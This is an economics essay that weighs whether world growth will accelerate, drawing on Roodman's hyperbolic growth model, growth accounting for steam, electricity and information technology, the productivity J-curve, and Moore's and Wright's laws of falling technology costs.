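The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's data, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. Average growth therefore rose clearly, from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.064% in the second. If the population in the year 1 was really 252 million, or 50% more, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. If it was only 112 million, the growth rate nearly tripled.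 Both alternatives are well within the margin of error for the year 1, which is plus or minus 75% according to a database that Roodman uses to judge the quality of the figures.

Roodman tested his result against errors of this kind by scaling the older figures up and then down, by a factor of about 2.7 for 10,000 BC, falling to almost 1 for recent years. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. This stability is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it also supports Garfinkel's complaint. Scaling the figures up removes more than half of the acceleration in output between the two ancient periods, yet B rises, so the estimate must depend mostly on what happened after 1500.

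Garfinkel found the same thing more directly when he fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700. He reported in the discussion under his post that the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data before industrialisation cannot rule out plain exponential growth.

He also looked at archaeological evidence that does not come from the old population tables. Some archaeologists make rough estimates of a region's past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bone, from each century. These studies often show a burst of growth in one period, which the researchers link to the start of intensive farming there. The bursts came at different times in different regions, so added together they could look like one smooth global acceleration.

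Christiano doubts that this evidence can support strong conclusions. Settled farmers leave different remains from people who move around, so a rise in the number of dated objects may reflect a new way of life as well as a larger population. He also thinks a smooth process with large random shocks would produce similar bursts. Garfinkel himself sees about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for settling the question.

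Christiano largely accepts the criticism of the older population figures. He concludes that they should count for neither side, and he thinks the smooth curve does better on the remaining record, from 1500 onward. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 0.08% a year from the year 1 to 1500 and by 0.31% a year from 1500 to 1820, before steam power had spread far. Garfinkel answers that a transition between two kinds of economy could easily take several centuries, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave the Old World a one-time population boost. With so few observations, it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

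Roodman replied mainly that Garfinkel's test of the curve was too strict. Garfinkel mostly asked whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's work, but output reaches infinity for any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is well below 1. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but for a forecast the size of B matters almost as much as its sign. A B of 0.1 would put the explosion more than three centuries away, while 0.5, the upper end of Garfinkel's range, would put it 67 years away. If B were zero or below, the explosion would never happen.

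Roodman also acknowledges problems with his model. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and it was again above the 90th percentile when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that three such results in a row are strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman said that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

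Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair up to the 1960s.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The last seventy years are the best-measured part of the series. The table shows average annual growth in Roodman's data alongside the growth his fitted equation implies, given the economy's size at the start of each period.

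| Period | Population | Output per head | World output | Implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Growth in the 1950s and 1960s was more than twice what the equation implies, so part of the later slowdown was the end of an exceptional boom. Starting from 1950 and ignoring random shocks, the equation predicts output of only about $33 trillion in 2019, less than half the actual figure. But the world economy is now growing more slowly than the equation implies for its size.

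The boom can't explain what happened afterwards. Between 1980 and 2019, world output grew 3.7-fold. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have doubled, from 3.5% to 7.1%. Instead, it stayed between 3% and 4%. With B = 1, the prediction is much further off. An economy growing 5% a year in the mid-1960s should have been growing by more than 30% a year in 2019, and 30% is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

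Chance alone does not explain the slowdown well, at least not in the form that Roodman's model allows. Random shocks should fall above and below the expected path without any pattern. Instead, growth ran high through the nineteenth century, and from 1960 each observation was lower, relative to the model's predictions, than the one before. Roodman's test rejects independent shocks (p = 0.007). The slowdown could still be temporary if shocks can last for generations, but the model doesn't include such shocks, and adding them would also make its forecasts much less certain.

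Falling birth rates explain more of the slowdown. Growth in world output fell by about 1.5 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower population growth accounts for a little over half of that. Falling birth rates also matter for Kremer's theory, in which growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people. Extra output did this while most of humanity lived near subsistence, but stopped once families became richer and chose to have fewer children. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median year of explosion was 2175, with a standard error of almost fifty years, and even that date assumes that population growth will start rising again.

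The loop could still work without adding people, because a richer world can spend more on research, education and equipment. Growth in output per head should then have risen enough to make up for slower population growth. It did recover after 1990, from 1.3% a year in the 1980s to about 2.5%, but much of the recovery was catch-up growth in China and other poor countries, which cannot last indefinitely.

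The remaining possibility is that the pattern has ended. A reader of Christiano's essay argued for this using Christiano's preferred measure. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen by almost half, and the reader thought that output had never before doubled three times without growth speeding up. This claim is slightly too strong. In Roodman's data, output doubled three times between 2000 BC and AD 600, but by the end it was growing by only about 0.05% a year, compared with 0.07% before 2000 BC. Growth later picked up again, but Garfinkel distrusts these figures, so they are a weak precedent for a recovery now.

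The argument is still a serious problem for Christiano. He says the last few decades are short compared with the whole of history, but that is true only in years. Measured in doublings of output, the unit he recommends, the period of slower growth is a substantial part of history since 10,000 BC, roughly three doublings out of fifteen or sixteen.

It is well established that the growth rate of world output rose between 1820 and the 1960s and has not risen further since. The rise shows that growth rates can change greatly within a few generations. The lack of further acceleration is evidence against using the same equation to predict the next change, and it should carry more weight than the ancient figures because recent output is much better measured. A forecaster can still give some weight to renewed acceleration, as Christiano and Roodman do, but the curve no longer gives a reliable date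 for it.

### One curve and many technologies

Christiano uses the curve to forecast when ambitious technologies will arrive. He argues that someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to know when people would fly to the Moon or cure a given disease could have ignored the details and predicted only when growth would take off, since almost every ambitious invention came soon after. He would forecast today's ambitious technologies the same way, by predicting when the world economy will start doubling every few years. He expects this in "a few doublings", or about 20 to 80 years.

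The lesson is less useful than it looks. In Roodman's data, output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BC and 1820, which is more than a few, and at the present pace nine doublings would take about two centuries. The method also gives roughly the same date for every ambitious technology, so it can't help determine whether computers, new energy sources or something else will cause the acceleration. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but he bases this on what machines might be able to do, and the output series contains no evidence for it.

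The curve also fits worst at the technological frontier, where it would be most relevant to computing. Roodman tested his model on output per head in France, which he used to represent the frontier because of its long records. In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, the median economy explodes around 6700 BC, and in those starting from the present, it explodes in 2065, with a standard error of 43 years. The model cannot reproduce thousands of years of almost no income growth followed by a sudden rise.

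Even a better curve would not isolate the effect of one invention. Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations, and only eight of them fall in the period since 1950, when businesses began to use computers. Those eight reflect the combined effects of computing, the postwar recovery, the fall in birth rates, the oil shocks and the rise of China. The growth rate stayed flat while computers spread, but it might have fallen without them. The series would look the same whether computers contributed a tenth of that growth or half of it.

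## What steam, electricity and computers did to growth

Economists use growth accounting to separate one technology's contribution from everything else that affects growth. They have applied it in detail to steam, electricity and information technology (IT). The method extends the calculation of total factor productivity (TFP) by treating the new technology as a separate kind of capital, which a separate industry makes:

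growth of output per hour = (s₁ · k₁ + s₂ · k₂) + (w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂)

The number 1 marks the new technology and 2 marks the rest of the economy. The first bracket covers the gains from using more equipment, where k is the growth of capital per hour worked and s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of that capital. The second bracket covers the gains from producing things more efficiently, where a is TFP growth in each industry and w is the industry's sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP).

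Suppose income from computers is 4% of national income and computing equipment per hour worked grows by 20% a year. This increase adds 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. If the share were 0.1%, the same 20% growth would add 0.02 points.

Actual estimates add up several such products. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for the United States between 1974 and 1990. Computer hardware earned 1.0% of income and grew by 28.8% a year, which contributed 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. Software earned 0.8% and grew by 14.7%, and communication equipment earned 1.5% and grew by 7.7%, so each contributed about 0.12 points. More efficient production of computers and chips added another 0.17, for a total of about 0.7 points a year.

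### How much each technology added

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth in output per hour (points a year) | Years from the invention to mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 11 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 46 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 71 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 91 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 121 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 27 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.37 | 42 |
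| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | 53 |
| IT, US | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 26 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 41 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 49 |

The steam figures, which include railways, come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). The electricity figures come from *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021), and the IT figures from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). The starting points for the last column are James Watt's steam engine patent in 1769, the first commercial power stations in 1882 and the microchip in 1959.

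Steam contributed most to growth between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. But Crafts and Woltjer's own figures for steam, 0.30 points for 1830–70 and 0.31 for 1870–1910, look more like a long plateau than a peak. Electricity contributed most in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. IT contributed most between 1995 and 2004, about 40 years after the microchip and more than 50 years after the first electronic computers.

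Crafts and Woltjer call IT the notable exception to the rule that general-purpose technologies take a long time to affect growth. They are right that its early effect was larger, but that effect took no less time to peak. About 26 years after the microchip, IT was adding 0.77 percentage points to annual growth, while electricity at nearly the same age was adding 0.10.

IT also accounted for a much larger share of total growth than steam or electricity did. At its peak, steam supplied about a third of the growth in British output per hour, which was then a little over 1% a year. Electricity supplied about a sixth of American growth in the 1920s. In Oliner and Sichel's figures for 1996 to 2001, which Crafts also reports, IT supplied 1.79 of 2.43 percentage points of growth, or nearly three-quarters.

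The electricity estimate is the least certain of the three. In 2001 Crafts put electricity's contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 points, using assumptions chosen to give an upper bound. About 0.7 points of that were spillovers, meaning gains to the users of electrical equipment beyond what they paid for it. Crafts and Woltjer allow only 0.23 points for spillovers, and without any their estimate falls to 0.14. The 0.98 figure would put electricity's contribution above IT's before 1995 but below IT's peak.

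Estimates for IT also vary. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh defined income more broadly, which gave IT a smaller share. They estimated that using IT contributed 0.32 percentage points to growth in 1973–90, 0.35 in 1990–95 and 0.63 in 1995–98. Including the production of IT equipment raises the last figure to 1.07. This is well below Oliner and Sichel's estimate for the late 1990s, but both pairs found a sharp rise after 1995.

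Part of IT's lead could come from better measurement. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so they record a large price cut when a new machine costs the same as the old one but runs twice as fast. Nobody has comparable price indexes for steam engines. Crafts compared American computer prices with British ones, which lacked this adjustment, and estimated that it added a little under 0.2 points a year to IT's contribution. Without the adjustment, IT's contribution before 1995 would still be far larger than steam's and about equal to the 0.56 points he estimated for electricity over the whole period from 1899 to 1929.

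A more basic limitation is that every figure in the table is a poor estimate of how much growth would have been lost without the invention. Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed but doesn't account for what people would have done instead. Without steam engines, mill owners would have bought more water wheels. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

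### Why the gains came late

New technologies are slow to raise overall growth partly because they start with almost no share of the economy. If spending on a technology begins at 0.1% of GDP and grows 10% a year faster than GDP, it takes 39 years to reach 4%.

Steam took even longer because the early engines were expensive to run. In 1830, steam supplied British industry with 160,000 horsepower, no more than water did. One steam horsepower in a textile mill cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but the annual cost of a horsepower fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. High-pressure steam could save a lot of coal, but it required stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his engine, 5 by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and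 cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

In a 1991 essay comparing the computer with the dynamo, the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout of factories was the main reason electricity was slow to raise productivity. Many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials more easily and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, which also saved capital. But it rarely made sense to scrap a factory that still worked, so the change took decades.

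The productivity figures for the 1920s fit this account. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. David and Gavin Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth rose more in those that adopted separate motors more widely. According to Crafts, their result implies that the motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, half of the increase. This is a correlation, and well-run industries may have been quicker both to adopt motors and to improve in other ways, but it is the most direct evidence for David's explanation.

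Other technologies also needed reorganisation. Steam moved workers into factories, and IT required firms to reshape their administration (IMF, 2025). In 1987, before most firms had done this, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Many economists treated this as a paradox, but Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why they expected so much so soon. IT equipment earned only 3.3% of national income between 1974 and 1990, yet it was already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had.

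The comparison with electricity also led to forecasts. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (July 1999) saw signs of a coming phase of faster TFP growth. Productivity was already rising quickly by then, but the boom ended around 2004. A later article, *Will history repeat itself?*, pointed out that electrification had also gone through a slowdown at a similar stage before productivity accelerated again. It was reasonable to hope for a similar recovery, but one earlier case does not establish a pattern. Productivity growth did not recover quickly. In *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) put growth in business output per hour at just over 0.5% a year between 2010 and 2015.

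### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics. When a firm installs new software, its staff spend time redesigning their work and training each other. This is an investment because it creates know-how that will be useful for years, but national accounts mostly leave that know-how out. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) model how this omission affects measured productivity.

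Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. A new technology arrives, and for five years workers who would have made 5 of those units reorganise their workplaces instead. Statisticians record output of 95 with the same labour and capital, so measured total factor productivity falls by 5%. The economy is still producing 100 units, including 5 units of know-how that the statisticians don't count.

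The workers then return to their usual jobs, and output rises to 108. The economy now has 25 units of know-how. If know-how earns a return of 12% a year, it accounts for 3 units of the new output, and true TFP has risen by 5%, from 100 to 105. But statisticians never counted the know-how as capital, so they attribute the whole rise in output to TFP and measure it as growing by almost 14%, from 95 to 108. On a graph, measured TFP dips and then climbs steeply, in the shape of a J.

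Official figures understate TFP growth while investment in know-how is rising quickly, and overstate it later, when firms invest less and use the know-how they have already built.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that correcting for know-how connected with computer hardware and software raises the level of US total factor productivity (TFP) at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The working-paper version puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Because the gap widened between those dates, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

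This correction is substantial but too small to explain the slowdown after 2004. IT's contribution to annual growth was almost 0.9 percentage points lower in 2004–12 than in 1995–2004, a drop about three times the size of the correction. Since the official figures also understated growth before 2004, correcting both periods removes even less of the slowdown.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because anyone who expects a technology to transform the economy can explain weak productivity as the curve's early dip. The explanation is only useful if someone estimates the hidden investment separately, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. They found small but growing effects for AI as of 2018.

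### Growth of 2% a year

US income per head has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), rising almost twentyfold. Electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones all arrived during this time without a lasting increase in the growth rate. This record is the best evidence for expecting growth to continue at its old pace, because it covers many major inventions in a country at the technological frontier.

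Growth was less steady underneath. The table shows Crafts and Woltjer's figures for the United States.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1909–1919 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1919–1929 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1948–1960 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1960–1973 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1973–1989 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1989–2000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

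Income per head equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per head. It can therefore stay close to a 2% growth trend while productivity growth speeds up and slows down, as long as changes in hours per head offset those swings. Hours per head fell for much of the first half of the twentieth century, as working weeks became shorter, and rose after 1970, as more women took paid jobs.

New technologies can raise growth for a decade or so, even though the long-run trend is steady. Between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, growth in US output per hour rose by 0.9 percentage points, and in Oliner and Sichel's accounts IT's contribution rose by the same amount. But the increase did not last. IT's extra contribution in 1995–2004, compared with its earlier pace, left output per hour about 7% higher, as we would expect from a level effect.

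Jones suggests another possibility, that growth would have slowed without these inventions. As older technologies run out of improvements, new ones make up for the loss. AI might then be the latest idea that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer, a possibility Jones calls pessimistic.

The accounts for recent decades fit this idea quite well. Between 1974 and 2012, the industries that produce IT supplied 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of annual TFP growth in the United States, although they were a small part of the economy. When IT's contribution fell after 2004, no other technology made up for it, and productivity growth slowed. However, subtracting IT's contribution doesn't show how the economy would have grown without it, because the engineers and investors would have turned to something else, and nobody knows how productive that would have been.

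Jones's explanation and the simpler one lead to similar forecasts if AI turns out to be like earlier inventions, but to different forecasts without AI. If new technologies have been holding growth up, 2% is not a natural rate that the economy returns to, and a few decades without a major invention would lower growth.

A third interpretation, based on TFP, is that the pace of technological progress did change, though a graph of income per head shows little of this change. TFP growth more than tripled between 1909–19 and 1960–73, then fell by more than three-quarters. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds the same rise and fall in two other series, with a peak in the 1950s and growth of 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.

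The famous inventions explain only part of the rise. The economist Robert Gordon associates four groups of industries with the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They are electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. Crafts and Woltjer report estimates that these industries together contributed 0.49 percentage points to annual TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, only slightly more than IT-producing industries did later. The other industries contributed 0.80 points, more than twice as much as they did between 1974 and 2012. TFP therefore grew faster in the earlier period mainly because productivity was rising across more of the economy. Crafts and Woltjer say that economists do not fully understand why.

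Of these interpretations, the change in TFP growth has the most direct support, because the accounts show it. Jones's idea is plausible but hard to test. The inverted U makes 2% growth a less secure assumption for forecasters than the income graph suggests, since the growth of technology at the frontier has risen and fallen by large factors within a few decades. But it gives little support to a forecast of explosive growth, because even at its peak TFP grew by only about 2% a year.

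### Why IT's share of the economy stayed small

A technology can keep getting cheaper for decades without becoming a large share of the economy. Jones notes that the number of transistors on a person's desktop computer rose by a factor of 100 million over about half a century, but that IT's share of US output stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% between 1985 and 2025.

Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of computing falls by 20% a year and people buy 25% more each year, spending does not change, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. In a growing economy, computing's share of total spending would then fall slightly. For that share to rise quickly, buyers would have to increase their purchases much faster than prices fell. They have bought enormous amounts of computing, but only enough to raise its share slowly.

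The share depends on how it is measured. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, the income earned by all IT equipment rose from 3.3% of the total in 1974–90 to 6.3% in 1996–2001, while the output of the industry that makes the equipment rose from 1.4% to 2.5%. These increases helped cause the boom of the late 1990s, because IT's contribution to economic growth depends on its share as well as its own growth rate. But the increases were small compared with the fall in prices.

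A small share limits the effect of further progress. At a constant share of 4%, equipment that grows by 25% a year adds one percentage point to annual growth. To add ten points, it would have to grow by 250% a year. Software is about 2% of GDP, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the United States only about 2% richer, because other tasks would still hold production back. His model assumes "weak links", meaning that one task cannot easily replace another. If tasks could replace each other more easily, the gain would be much larger.

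The falling cost of computing is therefore not enough to justify a forecast of faster growth. A forecaster who expects computing to have a much larger effect needs a reason to think its share will grow.

### Machines that multiply work and machines that replace it

Nordhaus argues that AI may not belong with steam and electricity, because those technologies multiplied human work, whereas sufficiently capable AI would replace the intelligence that makes human work valuable. In his example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

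The effect on total output is smaller. An airline without pilots still pays for fuel, aircraft and mechanics. If pilots account for 10% of its costs, replacing them makes flights at most 10% cheaper. The gain becomes very large only when machines also replace the mechanics, the factory workers who build the aircraft and the researchers who design better ones.

Earlier machines also replaced intellectual work, though only in narrow jobs. Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Demand for their skill vanished after calculating machines became common around 1900. The economy had plenty of other work for people, and growth continued at about its old pace. Economists who expect AI to follow the same pattern point out that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Nordhaus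 agrees that this happened in the past, but argues that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than people invent new ones.

No earlier technology replaced people across most of the economy. The steady growth of the last 150 years is good evidence about machines that take over some tasks and leave the rest to people, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly everything. The long delays seen with earlier technologies might not recur. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit from electric motors, but a machine that could do a whole job might fit into an existing workplace with less reorganisation.

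Growth accounting gives an idea of how replacing workers with machines would affect growth. Wages are roughly 60% of US income. If machines took over work that earns half of that, or 30% of income, and the supply of those machines grew by 20% a year, they would add 0.30 × 20 = 6 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 0.8 points at a 4% share. But this assumes the share would stay at 30% as the machines became cheaper. If their price fell as computer prices did, and people did not buy enough extra output to offset the fall, the share would shrink and the extra growth would fade.

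The Industrial Revolution shows the risk of relying too much on growth figures from a technology's first decades. Crafts and Woltjer put British TFP growth at only 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830, while older estimates, which gave too much weight to the cotton industry, had put it above 1.4%. An economist in 1830 with today's figures would have found that steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, and would have seen little sign of a major change. A small early contribution is therefore weak evidence that a technology will never matter much, though most technologies that never matter would also make a small contribution at first.

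In 1965, the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon believed that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks that if Simon was right about computers, he was probably wrong about productivity. Growth since 1965 has matched Simon's forecast, but for most of that time computers could do only a small part of human work, so the record does not show which of them is right.

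## Price and performance trends in single technologies

Computing is a small part of the economy, but its productivity has grown faster than that of any other good or service on record. Nordhaus puts the decline in the cost of a standard computation at 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This figure makes sense as growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys, which means the price fell by about 35% a year (1/1.53 = 0.65). It can't be a literal fall in price, because computation would then have become about 10^24 times cheaper by 2014. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) gives a similar figure for the growth of computer power, 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

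Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measures computing power in units of roughly one person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single test suits both a Victorian adding machine and a modern computer, so he built the series by linking several. He used the speed of addition for early machines, then a formula that also covers features such as memory, and finally standard test programs. Errors could build up along such a chain, so a colleague checked it by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times by the linked index, which is close for a comparison of this size.

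The table converts Nordhaus's estimates, which he gives as logarithmic rates, into ordinary annual price falls.

| Period | Annual fall in the price of computation | Years for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 |

The rapid decline in the price of computing began during the Second World War. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in 1944, although the data can't distinguish that year from the ones around it. Calculators were already saving time in 1909, when Burroughs reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one of its machines. But efficiency rose perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the war. Nordhaus's comparison of typical machines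 suggests gains of around 3% a year, which he thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. The early data are crude, and his regression cannot distinguish the pre-war price trend from zero.

This was a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the average growth rate. It was easy to see because the price had barely moved for decades and then fell about 90-fold between 1945 and 1955. A rise in national growth from 2% to 3% would be far harder to detect over ten years.

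The later rate also varied. Nordhaus finds a statistically significant speed-up from 1985, after a slower period whose timing and cause he could not determine. The time the price of computing took to halve ranged from about eleven months to more than three years, so even the best-known trend in technology is only roughly steady.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extend the record to 2022. Until about 2004, chip makers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power. After that, heat limited how fast each processor could run, so manufacturers put several processor cores on a chip instead. The time a chip needs to finish one task therefore fell more slowly from about 2005, but the number of tasks it can finish in a given time kept rising at roughly its old pace until about 2015. Allowing for graphics chips and cloud computing,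 Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, though the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. Their performance tests come mostly from high-end servers, so the results may be less accurate for ordinary computers and phones.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. A decade later he expected a slower pace, which people usually quote as a doubling every 18 months to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

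p(t) = p₀ · e^(−mt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start and m is the rate at which it falls.

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, in a study of aircraft, that cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

p(x) = a · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the same percentage, however long the doubling takes. If w is 1/3, for example, the cut is 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Moore's law, taken literally, implies that progress depends only on the date.

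The two rules give identical forecasts as long as production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year and w is 1/3, cost falls at 10% a year under Wright's law, the same as under Moore's law with m = 0.10. If that growth rate then doubled to 60%, cost would fall at 20% a year under Wright's law but still at 10% under Moore's. An investment boom should therefore speed up progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

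Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. One of the four assumed that cost depends on annual production, as it would if all gains came from economies of scale. The rest combined these ideas or added a delay. At each date, the researchers fitted every rule to the earlier data alone, forecast the later costs and recorded the errors. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data the forecaster has already seen.

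Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The rule based on annual production was less accurate over short periods, which suggests that manufacturers learn from experience as well as benefiting from scale. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

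The two rules nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which made their forecasts almost the same. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports another near-tie in a later test, with Wright's law only slightly ahead and both rules usually erring in the same direction by a similar amount. To separate them, researchers would need many industries in which the growth of production had changed sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had no such industries in their data. Their tests are good evidence that costs fall predictably while an industry grows in its usual way, but little evidence of what would happen if investment suddenly surged.

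The series were also short, covering between 10 and 39 years each. Nagy and colleagues cite other work in which information technology improved superexponentially over longer periods, and they suspect that Moore's law would fall further behind with longer series. Nordhaus's table partly supports this. The price of computation fell faster after 1985 than before, but its slow decline in the decade from 1975 does not fit a smooth acceleration.

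### Cost as a random walk

A forecast is much more useful if we know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law. They let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost and assumed that

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. This process is called a random walk with drift. The effect of each shock persists, so the next forecast starts from the latest cost. A forecaster using an ordinary trend line would instead expect cost to return to the line after a year of high prices.

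To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from today's y and add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and since they are independent their variances add up to K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. This mistake recurs every year, so over τ years it grows τ-fold and its variance grows τ²-fold. Together these give

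variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons most of the error comes from new shocks. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, the uncertain drift matters more, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. (Having to estimate K adds a further correction, which is important only when m is small.)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, each from six years of data. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be mainly because shocks carry over, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed 63% of each shock to recur in the following year, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly all horizons, but they had chosen 63% to produce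 this match. Estimates from each technology's data separately average only about 25%, so the larger figure may be compensating for other faults in the model.

Solar modules make a good worked example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of cost had changed by an average of −0.10 a year, with K = 0.15. The central forecast for 2023, in 2013 dollars, is therefore

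0.82 · e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

The variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m), or 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), which is 0.29 and gives a standard deviation of 0.54. A 95% band extends about two standard deviations either way, so the forecaster divides and multiplies $0.30 by e^1.08, or 2.95, to get a band from $0.10 to $0.89. If shocks carry over, each one eventually moves cost by 1.63 times its initial size, which raises the standard deviation to 0.73 and widens the band to between $0.07 and $1.29.

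The top of this band is eighteen times the bottom, even though the trend was estimated from 33 years of data. The direction of change is much more certain than its size. These numbers imply only about an 8% chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

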